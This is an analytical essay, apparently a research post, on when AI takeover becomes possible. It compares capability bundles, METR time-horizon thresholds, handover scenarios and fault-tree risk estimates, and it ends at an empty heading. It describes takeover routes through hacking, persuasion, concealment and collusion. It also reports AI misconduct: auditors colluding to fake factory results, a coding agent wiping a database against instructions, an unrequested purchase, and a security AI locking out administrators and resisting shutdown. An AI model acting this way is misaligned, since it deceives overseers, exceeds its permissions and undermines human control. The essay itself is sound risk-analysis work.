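The weapons and persuasion scenarios require nearly the same capabilities, though they look like very different ways to take over. The front page tracks eight capabilities in all, and the two scenarios require seven and six of them, so they must share at least five. If the slowest capability to develop is a shared one, such as long-horizon planning, both routes could open at the same moment even though their bundles differ.

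TakeOverBench lists only AI development as a requirement for self-improvement, which is essentially the single-threshold view, so it includes both sides of the dispute. But its capability sets aren't directly comparable. The self-improvement set contains only the ability that starts the process, and the system would presumably still need to plan, hack or persuade later. The weapons set appears to contain everything the AI would use during the takeover. Needing one capability rather than seven also doesn't necessarily make self-improvement easier, since the required level of AI development may be harder to reach than the other seven capabilities combined.

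The list of capabilities needed for collusion is also short because these AIs already hold powerful positions, and so do not have to break into anything or copy themselves elsewhere.

### Where deception went

TakeOverBench's front page attributes its eight capabilities to Shevlane and colleagues, who listed nine, including deception, which the front page omits. TakeOverBench describes its method as matching benchmarks to all nine capabilities. Its *Benchmarks* contains nine tests, but two of them concern weapons, one chemical and one biological, and none concerns deception.

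The TakeOverBench site gives no reason for leaving out deception. The most likely explanation is that TakeOverBench relies on public benchmarks, and deception is hard to test because a model that is good at it might hide the fact. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some developers of safety tests do measure it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates models on strategic deception, along with cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication.

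The omission of deception also seems inconsistent with the site's own scenarios. TakeOverBench's scenario *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* cites a paper on AI agents that deceive people by hiding messages to each other inside innocent-looking text, yet deception is not among the three capabilities in the collusion set. The site's omission of deception is therefore very weak evidence that an AI could take over without it.

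### Eight hours or forty

Defining a bundle means setting a required level for each capability as well as naming it, and these levels can be rough. TakeOverBench, for example, measures long-horizon planning by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The site originally gave a score of 100% for a horizon of eight hours.

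On the day of the launch, Thomas Kwa commented under Otto's announcement that METR did not think eight hours was enough autonomy for takeover, and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours. When another reader asked whether METR had an official view on this, Kwa said that "working lower bound" might be too strong, and that 40 hours was more like a first guess at a warning threshold. He did not know the exact reasoning behind it, but said that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work.

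Hugo Save, who had done most of the site's benchmark research, agreed that eight hours was somewhat arbitrary. A week after the launch, the site had moved to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a horizon of just under five hours, so it now scores 12%. On the old scale it would have scored about 60%. A reader could have gone from thinking AI was more than halfway there to thinking it had barely started, although the model was the same.

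Forty hours is still the better choice, because it is at least partly tied to an account of how things might go wrong. METR focuses on two developments that it sees as precursors to serious takeover risk. One is AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is *rogue replication*, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, and avoid being shut down. In its November 2025 evaluation, METR judged that overall takeover risk is probably low if AI systems can do neither, though it noted other possible paths, such as sabotage inside AI companies.

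This is a sensible compromise between one threshold and many, because the routes may differ greatly in their later stages but still depend on one of two early steps. METR explains why each step is demanding. A tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, because reviewing AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A system replicating on its own would have to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to catch it.

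At that time, METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. Other reasonable extrapolations mostly stayed below 20 hours. METR had grounds for considering even 20 hours too low for either precursor, but much less evidence that 40 would be enough.

Such long horizons were also difficult to measure. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to include 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. An eight-hour threshold was roughly at the limit of what the tests could measure well, and a more meaningful threshold was well beyond it.

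Using one level for every scenario is also a problem because different scenarios may require different amounts of planning. Kwa's 40 hours concerned rogue replication and faster AI research, but TakeOverBench applies the figure to planning in general. A colluding AI that already runs a ministry might need to plan for years, while a system launching a computer attack might need to plan only for a weekend. Otto accepts that nobody knows which level would permit a takeover, and hopes eventually to set separate red lines for each scenario.

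### Adding up the parts

Bengio and colleagues found that experts do not agree on which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control. Testing the abilities separately leaves much uncertainty, they explain, because an AI would have to use several in sequence, over a long period and in the real world. Abilities may also interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand, so even if experts agreed on a threshold, people might not know when AI had crossed it.

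For example, an AI that can recognise a test is not very worrying if it can do nothing harmful. If it is also an excellent hacker, it could hide its hacking skill from testers and use it later. Scoring each ability separately and adding the results would underestimate the danger of the two together.

Average scores can be misleading even within one ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scores 68% for self-proliferation on TakeOverBench. In UK AI Security Institute tests described by Bengio and colleagues, this model and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other parts of self-proliferation. Models of that period could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An AI that could do everything except pass those checks would score highly but still be unable to self-proliferate, unless it found a person to pass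 them or a way to avoid them.

Some of the benchmarks are also only loosely related to the capabilities they are supposed to represent. For political strategy, TakeOverBench uses ForecastBench, a test of predicting future events. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that forecasting world affairs well could be a sign of political skill, but many people who can predict an election could not win one. Researchers can now test some abilities more directly, for example by checking whether a model will copy itself or resist being shut down. These tests help show which capabilities in a bundle exist, but they cannot show that an AI could combine them.

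### Are the lists more than guesswork?

It is easy to write a plausible list of what a takeover requires, and the existing lists disagree. Shevlane and colleagues include weapons acquisition and AI development, which Bengio and colleagues leave out. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to work out what others believe and want, which Shevlane and colleagues treat as part of deception and political strategy. Both lists include deception, persuasion and self-replication, which are also among the five areas tested in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Some of the differences reflect the lists' different purposes, since an AI might escape control without acquiring weapons.

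The accounts of takeover behind the lists often lack detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a "notable lack" of step-by-step explanations of how AI could get from its current abilities to threatening humanity. Without those steps, it is hard to tell whether a route requires a listed ability or the ability only sounds dangerous.

TakeOverBench acknowledges that it wrote its own scenarios and linked capabilities to them. The sources for its scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* include Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign and a news report of Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. These may make the scenario more believable, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive six required capabilities from them.

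The page also conflates two claims. The heading of its list, "Dangerous capabilities required", suggests that each capability is necessary, so the takeover would fail if any were missing. But the text says that such a takeover becomes possible once AI has all of them, which means that together they are sufficient. A list can meet one condition without the other, and working out when a route opens requires both. If the list omits something essential, people may conclude too early that a takeover is possible. If it includes something an AI could do without, they may think they are safe when they are not.

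The best reply is that researchers have started to examine the scenarios more systematically. Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem* describes a review that the Observatory is conducting with MIT's FutureTech research group and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The team is collecting *threat models* (accounts of the causes and steps by which AI could produce an existential catastrophe) and the ways people have classified them.

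The reviewers published their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the selection rules to suit the results. They include documents that develop a threat model or a classification, and exclude those that only cite one or assume one to discuss solutions. They began by searching academic databases and the Alignment Forum, and are asking researchers to suggest anything missing, including blog posts and book chapters. They are still gathering and screening documents.

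The review could show which abilities recur across many independent accounts, which appear in only one, and which steps everyone assumes without explaining. But it will collect judgements, and a widely shared judgement about takeover could still be wrong. For the more ambitious work after the review, Otto plans to set a red line for each capability in each threat model, check whether existing benchmarks can measure it, and build new ones where they cannot. Until someone does this, the claim that routes need different bundles is much better supported than any particular account of what those bundles contain.

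## The view that the threshold depends on what people hand over

What an AI would need for a takeover depends on what it starts with. A system on a single rented server has to get money, machines and access before it can do much with its abilities. One that already runs a country's factories has most of these things because people gave them to it. On this view, no capability threshold depends on the AI alone, because the more people hand over, the less capable a system has to be to take the rest.

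### Seven takeovers with different starting positions

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Clarke and Martin compared seven prominent stories of how AI might take over, by writers including Bostrom and Christiano. They count an outcome as a takeover if AI systems with goals that people would not want end up making the most consequential decisions about the future, even if people gave them that power. Their companion piece, *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (2021), identifies the abilities each story assumes. The table lists the stories roughly from most to least demanding.

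| Story | Where the AI systems start | What a takeover then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One new system with almost no resources | Defeating all opposition from nothing |
| Soft takeoff | One project with large resources and a lead over rival AI systems | Defeating both people and the rivals |
| Flash economy | Several systems that spread through industry within months | Building up and defending their own infrastructure |
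| Another alignment failure story | Systems throughout the economy, which people keep correcting | Seizing the sensors and records that people judge them by |
| Production web | Automated companies throughout the economy | Somewhat less, as they need not keep things looking good |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Systems throughout society during a war or disaster | Acting together while people are unusually vulnerable |
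| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems to which people keep delegating | Effectively nothing |

The brain-in-a-box scenario is essentially Bostrom's. People oppose the system almost as soon as it acts, so it has to be extremely capable to take over.

In Christiano's story, at the bottom of the table, people put AI systems in charge of policing, companies and much else, and judge them by measures such as reported crime or wealth on paper. The systems get very good at improving these measures, but the measures gradually stop reflecting what people want. People delegate more and more until they have lost control of the future. Because the systems never seize anything, Clarke and Martin put the capability required for takeover at "effectively nil".

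In another of Christiano's stories, the AI systems running a factory collude with the AI auditors who appraise its output, and report a great quarter when there was no real revenue. People fix this problem and others like it, and trust the systems more each time. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors by force. They need to be good at hacking, and perhaps at using drones, but they already have factories and money, so they need much less ability than a system that starts with nothing.

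The starting position also changes which abilities a system needs. Clarke and Martin expect a system that owns nothing to rely on persuasion and hacking to gain control of what belongs to others. A system that already has a strong position in the economy might only need to use what it has to defeat its opponents, for example with robotics, drones or biotechnology. Weak persuasion skills could therefore hold back the first system but hardly matter to the second, even if both are copies of the same model.

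A crisis can also lower the capability needed for takeover, as handover does. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, and their failures spread to others. A system too weak to take over under normal conditions might succeed during such a crisis.

The less capable the AI in a takeover scenario, the more the scenario depends on what people do. An account of a slow takeover, for example, has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying AI for years despite the warning signs. Clarke and Martin compare two precedents. States with nuclear weapons have not used them in every war where the weapons might have helped, which suggests that people can hold back from a very dangerous technology. But the world kept increasing its use of fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change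 appeared in the 1960s. AI seems more like fossil fuels if the profits come early but the harm comes late and falls mostly on people other than those who profit.

Researchers have taken the scenarios that require less capable AI about as seriously as the one that requires far more capable AI. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the respondents gave an 18% chance that the cause was steady delegation to AI and a 16% chance that it was a sudden superintelligence. These are guesses from around 2021, and they don't measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

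Still, one threshold depends mainly on the AI's own ability. If a system could defeat all opposition from a rented server, it would hardly matter what else people had given it. Given the world's defences, that level of ability is the most a takeover could require. What people hand over determines how far below that level a system could be and still succeed.

### Limiting what AI systems are given

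If handing more over to AI lowers the capability it needs for a takeover, people can raise that requirement again by handing over less. This is roughly what Stix and colleagues recommend, partly because they doubt that anyone can yet say how capable a dangerous system would have to be. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the economic damage for only 12 because the rest weren't concrete enough.

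Like Bengio and colleagues, they found no agreement on which capabilities matter, at what level or in what combination. Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, those who worry about AI spreading by itself disagree about whether it would strictly need to be able to copy itself. The problem was still open in July 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

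Stix and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what people control directly: a system's affordances, its permissions and its *deployment context*, meaning the setting it works in and the job it does there. An AI that scans old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps choose the army's targets, though both work in a military setting. Affordances matter because, for instance, a system that can open cloud computing accounts can give itself more computing power. Permissions can narrow an affordance, for example by letting an AI with access to a social media site read posts but not publish any.

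Stix and colleagues work through the example of an AI that manages someone's email. At first it can use the internet, see the user's calendar and all their files, and delete messages. It doesn't need the internet to answer email, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them, so they would remove both powers. They would also let it see only which hours are free in the calendar, and attach files only from a folder that the user fills. The AI could still do its job, but it could do far less damage if it turned out to have bad aims.

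Such limits have to be more than instructions, because an AI system may act against its instructions if it has the technical means to. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. In another case, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The approach seems sensible for an inbox, but it is harder to sustain where the stakes are high. Every limit makes a system less useful, and a company or army that accepts the limits may fall behind one that doesn't. A very persuasive AI might also talk people into giving it more access. Stix and colleagues expect the world to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Their definition includes both access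 that people gave the AI and access it obtained itself.

Their argument is about loss of control rather than takeover, though, and they think an ordinary malfunction could cause it. If a faulty system shut down a continent's electricity, that would not be a takeover, because the system would not be ruling anyone.

### Abilities that people and other systems supply

People can supply skills as well as access, as Shevlane and colleagues noted, so no single system needs to have every skill a takeover requires. An AI that cannot do laboratory work might pay a laboratory to do it. It is then limited by the ability that is hardest to get from others, which may not be the one it is worst at.

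An AI that relies on people's skills also needs their cooperation. A hired chemist, for example, may ask what the work is for, refuse to do it or call the police. The AI therefore needs to hide its purpose or find someone who doesn't care, so a route that seemed to depend on laboratory skill may come to depend on concealment or manipulation.

Another AI might be a more willing partner, especially if it had similar goals, as in Sotala's example of a group that divides the work. The factory and its auditors cooperate this way on a small scale. The factory could not have faked its results if the auditors had been honest.

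But AI systems might also cooperate badly. In a variation on the production web, automated companies constantly try to exploit and defraud one another and end up in a chaotic war that kills people as a side effect. Dividing a bundle among many systems replaces some of the required abilities with a new one, the ability to make and keep deals. If AI systems are bad at this, they could cause a catastrophe in which no one takes over.

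### When nobody has to seize power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting case, in which people lose control although no AI system plots against them or even seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions cannot function without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies need workers, and they need customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

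AI could remove this dependence one sensible decision at a time. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so are faster. A government automates its offices to save money and its army to keep up with its rivals. As AI generates more of the country's income, the government relies less on taxing people's wages and has less reason to care what they think. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Since people grant all this power openly, the AI systems may not need to deceive anyone to get it.

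For a while, people might be richer than ever but have less and less influence. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

For such a takeover, AI systems have to be good enough at ordinary work to replace people in almost every role that matters, though they need no skill at taking over. That threshold is very demanding, and it has little to do with the abilities on most lists of dangerous capabilities. A system that excelled at hacking but could not manage a warehouse would not meet it.

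However, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make worthless. If that happens, people could become dependent on AI before it is better than they are.

A more basic objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Customers who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over could cause a major social conflict long before AI is able to do so.

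Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think competition would defeat it, because people who refuse to use AI would lose out to people who use it. Jedlička argues from social theory and historical analogies. This does not show that the resistance would win, but it is a good reason to doubt that the handover would be smooth.

### Whether handover changes the order of the routes

Handover can change which route to takeover opens first if it makes some routes easier by more than others. Suppose AI is at level 50 on some scale of ability and gains 10 points a year. If the cyber route requires level 60, the economic route 70 and the weapons route 90, they open in one, two and four years. If handover lowered every requirement by 10 points, each route would open a year earlier, in the same order. But if people let AI run their companies and gave it nothing else, the economic requirement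 alone might fall by 20 points. That route would then open immediately, a year before the cyber route.

Most of the powers people hand over to AI help with some routes to takeover much more than others. Control of a company's accounts, for example, helps an AI accumulate money but does little to help it design a pathogen. People are also more cautious about handing over some powers than others. Stix and colleagues would rule out giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits, but probably no one would say the same about payroll.

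Some kinds of handover help on nearly every route. An AI allowed to run any code on a computer can act without its user's knowledge, which would help it hack, commit fraud or design weapons. Power also spreads from one area to another. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, culture and the state may slip out of human control at different rates, but they expect influence over one to be used on the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public opinion. An AI that controlled enough companies could do the same, so an economic handover would make persuasion easier.

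This spread takes time, and it probably doesn't even out the differences completely. So handover can probably change the order of the routes, and that order may vary from place to place. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, and thinks its spread could even reverse. One country might automate its army first and another its banks. Giving its own AI systems few powers would not be enough to make a cautious country safe, since a system might build up its strength in a less cautious country. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say.

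### Whether people can take the power back

A takeover has to last, so it matters whether people can reverse a handover. A user can take seconds to withdraw an email assistant's permission to send messages. If people can withdraw larger powers as easily, a system gains little from them unless it can act before anyone notices or stop people from taking them away. A system that is handed power may therefore not need the ability to get it, but may still need the ability to keep it. In Christiano's story of steady delegation, AI systems need no ability to take over, but only because people never seriously try to reverse the delegation, or can't.

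A scenario from Stix and colleagues shows how hard a reversal might be. Companies and public services adopt an AI that is excellent at preventing security incidents. The AI comes to see human delays as a security risk, so it locks out administrators and treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI is embedded in backups and in the basic software of machines. Stix and colleagues put the damage at about $13 trillion, a very rough figure based on imagining two past hurricanes hitting the whole United States. This isn't a takeover, because people regain control, but the AI needed no special skill to become so hard to remove.

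Reversal also gets harder as people forget how to do the work. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes initial findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and makes people more likely to accept a system's answers without checking them. These findings concern individual users and are far from showing that a government could lose the ability to run its own tax system. But a government that had lost that ability could not simply switch the AI off, even if it had the legal right to.

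Some remedies create new kinds of dependence. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax its profits and share out the money. People would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also favour limits on what AI may own or decide, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more to gain from evading a limit when it sacrifices more wealth.

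A reader of Clarke and Martin's comparison offered a more hopeful precedent, noting that people once feared Standard Oil, AT&T and IBM would keep growing until they controlled everything, and that competition and innovation usually prevented this. One of the two writers replied that AI is different because the systems themselves might seek power. A simpler difference is that people ran the companies that overtook IBM. Competition might well bring down a powerful AI system too, but people would regain nothing if another AI took its place.

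## How separate routes set the date

If each route to takeover has its own bottleneck, takeover becomes possible when the first of those bottlenecks clears.

In symbols, let *t*(*r*, *c*) be the date when component *c* reaches the level that route *r* needs. The date *T* when takeover becomes possible is then

*T* = min over routes *r* of [ max over the components *c* of route *r* of *t*(*r*, *c*) ].

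The maximum is the date when a route's last component is in place, and the minimum is the earliest of those dates across all routes. The date *t* depends on the route as well as the component because two routes may need the same ability at different levels. For example, hiding from a bank's fraud filter is probably easier than hiding from an engineer who reads the system's logs every day.

Put this way, the argument is nearly true by definition. Anyone who thinks there are several routes with different requirements has to accept something like this formula, and most of the disagreement is about the dates that go into it.

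### An example in months

Nobody knows the real dates, so these are invented. They count months from now.

| Route | When each component is good enough | Route opens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Intrusion 6, autonomy 18, turning access into control 24, concealment 30 | 30 |
| Persuasion | Access to powerful people 15, persuasion 20, concealment 30 | 30 |
| Economic | Autonomy 18, business skill 28 | 28 |
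| Weapons | Design 12, concealment 30, production 40 | 40 |

The economic route opens first, so *T* is 28. AI became good enough at intrusion 22 months before that, so someone who watched only for intrusion would have raised the alarm too early. Someone who waited for every ability in the table would have raised it 12 months too late, when AI became able to produce weapons.

Now suppose the economic route also needs concealment, because people would shut down an AI's companies if they knew what it was planning. That route then opens in month 30, and *T* is 30. The cyber, persuasion and economic routes all open in the same month, and concealment acts as a single threshold for all three.

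If concealment arrives in month 10 instead, the routes again open at different times. Persuasion opens in month 20, cyber in month 24, the economic route in month 28 and weapons in month 40, so *T* is 20.

Routes that require different bundles of components can therefore still share a single threshold in practice. This would happen if the same component were the last to arrive on every route that could become feasible early, or if all the components arrived at about the same time, as they might if automated AI research quickly supplied whatever was missing.

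The order of arrival also affects which safety measures are worth having. In the original example, delaying concealment by a year would not change *T*, because the economic route doesn't need it. Delaying business skill by a year would delay *T* by only two months, because the cyber and persuasion routes open in month 30. But if every route needs concealment, delaying it by a year moves *T* from 30 to 42.

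*T* is the date when an attempt could first succeed, but the takeover may finish much later. If the economic route opens in month 28 and takes two years, a takeover begun that month would end in month 52. A cyber takeover that begins in month 30 and takes a week would end long before that.

### When the dates are uncertain

Putting a best guess for each date into the formula gives a biased answer. Suppose each of two routes opens in either month 20 or month 40, with equal chances and independently of the other. Each opens in month 30 on average. But the first to open does so in month 40 only if both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is month 25. Best guesses therefore make the first of several routes look too late. They also make a route that needs several components look too early. If it needs two components with those same uncertain dates, it opens in month 35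 on average.

A better question is how likely at least one route is to be open by a given date. Suppose there are four routes, each with four components, and each component has a 50% chance of being ready by then.

If all sixteen components are independent, each route has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 16, chance of being open. The chance that all four routes are closed is (15/16)⁴, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that at least one is open.

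If the four routes share one component, no route is open in the half of cases where that component is missing. In the other half, each route needs three more components, so it has a 1 in 8 chance of being open. All four are then closed with probability (7/8)⁴, about 59%, so at least one is open 41% of the time. Across all cases, at least one route is open about 21% of the time, which is half of 41%.

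If all the components arrive together, either every route is open or none is, and the chance is 50%.

Sharing a component makes takeover slightly less likely in this example, while having the components arrive together makes it more than twice as likely. More extreme assumptions have larger effects. If all four routes need the same four independent components, there is really only one route, and the chance of takeover falls to 6%. If each route's own components arrive together but the routes are independent, each route has a 50% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. So people who agree on the odds for every component could still disagree greatly about the odds of takeover.

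Real capabilities are probably closer to arriving together than to being independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". Their paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts, mainly about AI-enabled attacks. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is likely to be good at evading detection too. But the assumption is hard to replace, because the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of quantities. Ten quantities have 45 pairs, and the sixteen components here have 120.

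A rough alternative is to assume that one common cause affects every component. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each component has a 70% chance of being ready if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, so its overall chance is still 50%. At least one route is then open 67% of the time under fast progress and 3% under slow progress, or 35% on average. If the chances are 90% and 10% instead, the average rises to 49%.

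For abilities that improve whenever models improve, a figure near 50% is therefore a better guide than 23%. Factories and public trust depend on much more than better models, so routes that need them should fit this pattern less well.

### The formula as a fault tree

Engineers have long used *fault trees* to analyse dangers with several possible causes. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one event below it is enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

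The formula for *T* is a fault tree with an OR gate joining the routes and an AND gate joining each route's components. An AND gate opens at the latest of the dates below it, and an OR gate opens at the earliest. Engineers call the strict version of a bundle a *minimal cut set*, which is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, but only if none of them is missing.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for AI. At the top is a global catastrophe, and six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

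- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Efforts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

The last three conditions concern what the AI would choose to do, which the formula for *T* leaves out. The tree also has no separate branches for hacking, persuasion, business or weapons. Every path goes through self-improvement, so the tree is much closer to the single-threshold view. A fault tree can represent either side of the dispute, so drawing one does not show which is right.

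Barrett and Baum include catch-all branches for causes nobody has thought of, and they put a gate marked "AND/OR?" wherever they are unsure of the logic. For example, people could try to make an AI safe before it starts improving itself or while it does so, but it is unclear whether one successful effort would be enough or both must succeed. If each effort has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of an unsafe AI is 25% if one success is enough and 75% if both are needed. There is the same kind of uncertainty about whether the economic route needs concealment.

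They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain. A quantitative risk assessment released in June 2026 did assign them. It uses a *bowtie*, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, here the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. A fault tree on the left leads to the event, and its possible consequences are on the right. For each of six threats, the assessment multiplies the chance of the threat by the chances that the barriers against it fail. For an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, the result is 20% × 60% × 50% × 45%, or 2.7%. Adding up the six threats gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

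That interval is far too narrow. The simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some inputs cancel out low values for others. But if current alignment methods turned out to be worse than people think, several barriers would probably fail together. The same calculation gives about 30% with every input at the pessimistic end of its stated range, and about 4% with every input at the optimistic end.

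The inputs are also weak. According to their notes, many are inferred from sources that give no direct figure. Some attributions are wrong. For example, the assessment cites Carlsmith for a rate of about 65% at which power-seeking AI resists shutdown, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) assigns 65% to two different claims. The first is that it will be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems with certain dangerous properties by 2070. The second is that, if several earlier premises hold, some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.

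The assessment presents its agreement with expert estimates as encouraging, but its inputs came from some of the same experts. It also reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and concludes that later safeguards would catch most of the harm. However, its formula for that score already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% to remove that chance gives a severity of about 14, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, so the score offers no reassurance about what would happen after control was lost.

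### Does splitting a story into stages make it look unlikely?

The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two ways to estimate the chance of a disaster. In a *conjunctive* model, the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

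Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known conjunctive one. He multiplies six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. Advanced AI systems that plan strategically become feasible by 2070 (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against human wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
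4. Some of them do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By Silver's estimates, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two stages once he had passed the first four, but prediction markets at that point gave him 74%.

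Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate the probability of an outcome by splitting it into stages and multiplying the probabilities. They don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so adding stages can push the answer as low as they like.

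Treating the components of a bundle as independent can make a route look much less likely than it is. If a route needs four components and each has an independent 50% chance, the route has a 6% chance. But if AI has already become superb at hacking, planning and business, AI progress has gone very well, and the remaining component is probably more likely too. If the first component has a 50% chance, and the next three have chances of 70%, 80% and 90% once the earlier ones have arrived, the route has a 25% chance.

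Still, calling the method a fallacy seems wrong. Some things do require many steps, and one surprising election is weak evidence that forecasters who count them usually give probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had left out alternative paths because he thought them much less likely. A commenter who had taken part in a forecasting project recalled that its top forecasters split questions into stages all the time.

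Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a fairly weak check, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also notes that using fewer premises can hide steps that still have to happen, and he treats his estimate as a lower bound because a catastrophe could occur without all six original premises being true.

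Disjunctive estimates can be abused in the opposite way, because a determined pessimist can always think of another route. Some of the routes may be the same one under different names. Stealing from banks and stealing from currency exchanges, for example, would probably succeed or fail together. In the formula for *T*, adding a component can never make the date earlier and adding a route can never make it later, so whoever writes the lists has a lot of influence over the date.

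Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, writing as So8res) that any one of several failures could lead to disaster, because survival requires many things to go right. Researchers must solve the technical problems in time, a leading developer must recognise and use the solution, and governments must not get in the way. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He accepts that the requirements are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others, but he doesn't expect the world to be that competent.

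Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from almost the reverse assumption. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would save humanity: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban the research, AI's goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. It rises to 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

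The gap between Soares and Cappelen and colleagues comes largely from whether they think survival requires every safety condition to hold or just one. With four independent conditions that each have a 50% chance of holding, the chance of disaster is about 6% if any one is enough for survival and about 94% if all four are needed. To settle the disagreement, people have to argue about whether, for example, good oversight could save humanity from an AI with bad goals, rather than about whether to multiply the probabilities.

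Neither estimate gives the date of takeover, because both mix what AI could do with whether it would try and whether people would stop it. One commenter complained that Soares did not even list "early rogue AI will inevitably succeed in defeating us" as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for science, and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about three days of practice. That is decent evidence that some of the components a route requires could arrive very suddenly, but not that all of them would.

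### Where the formula goes wrong

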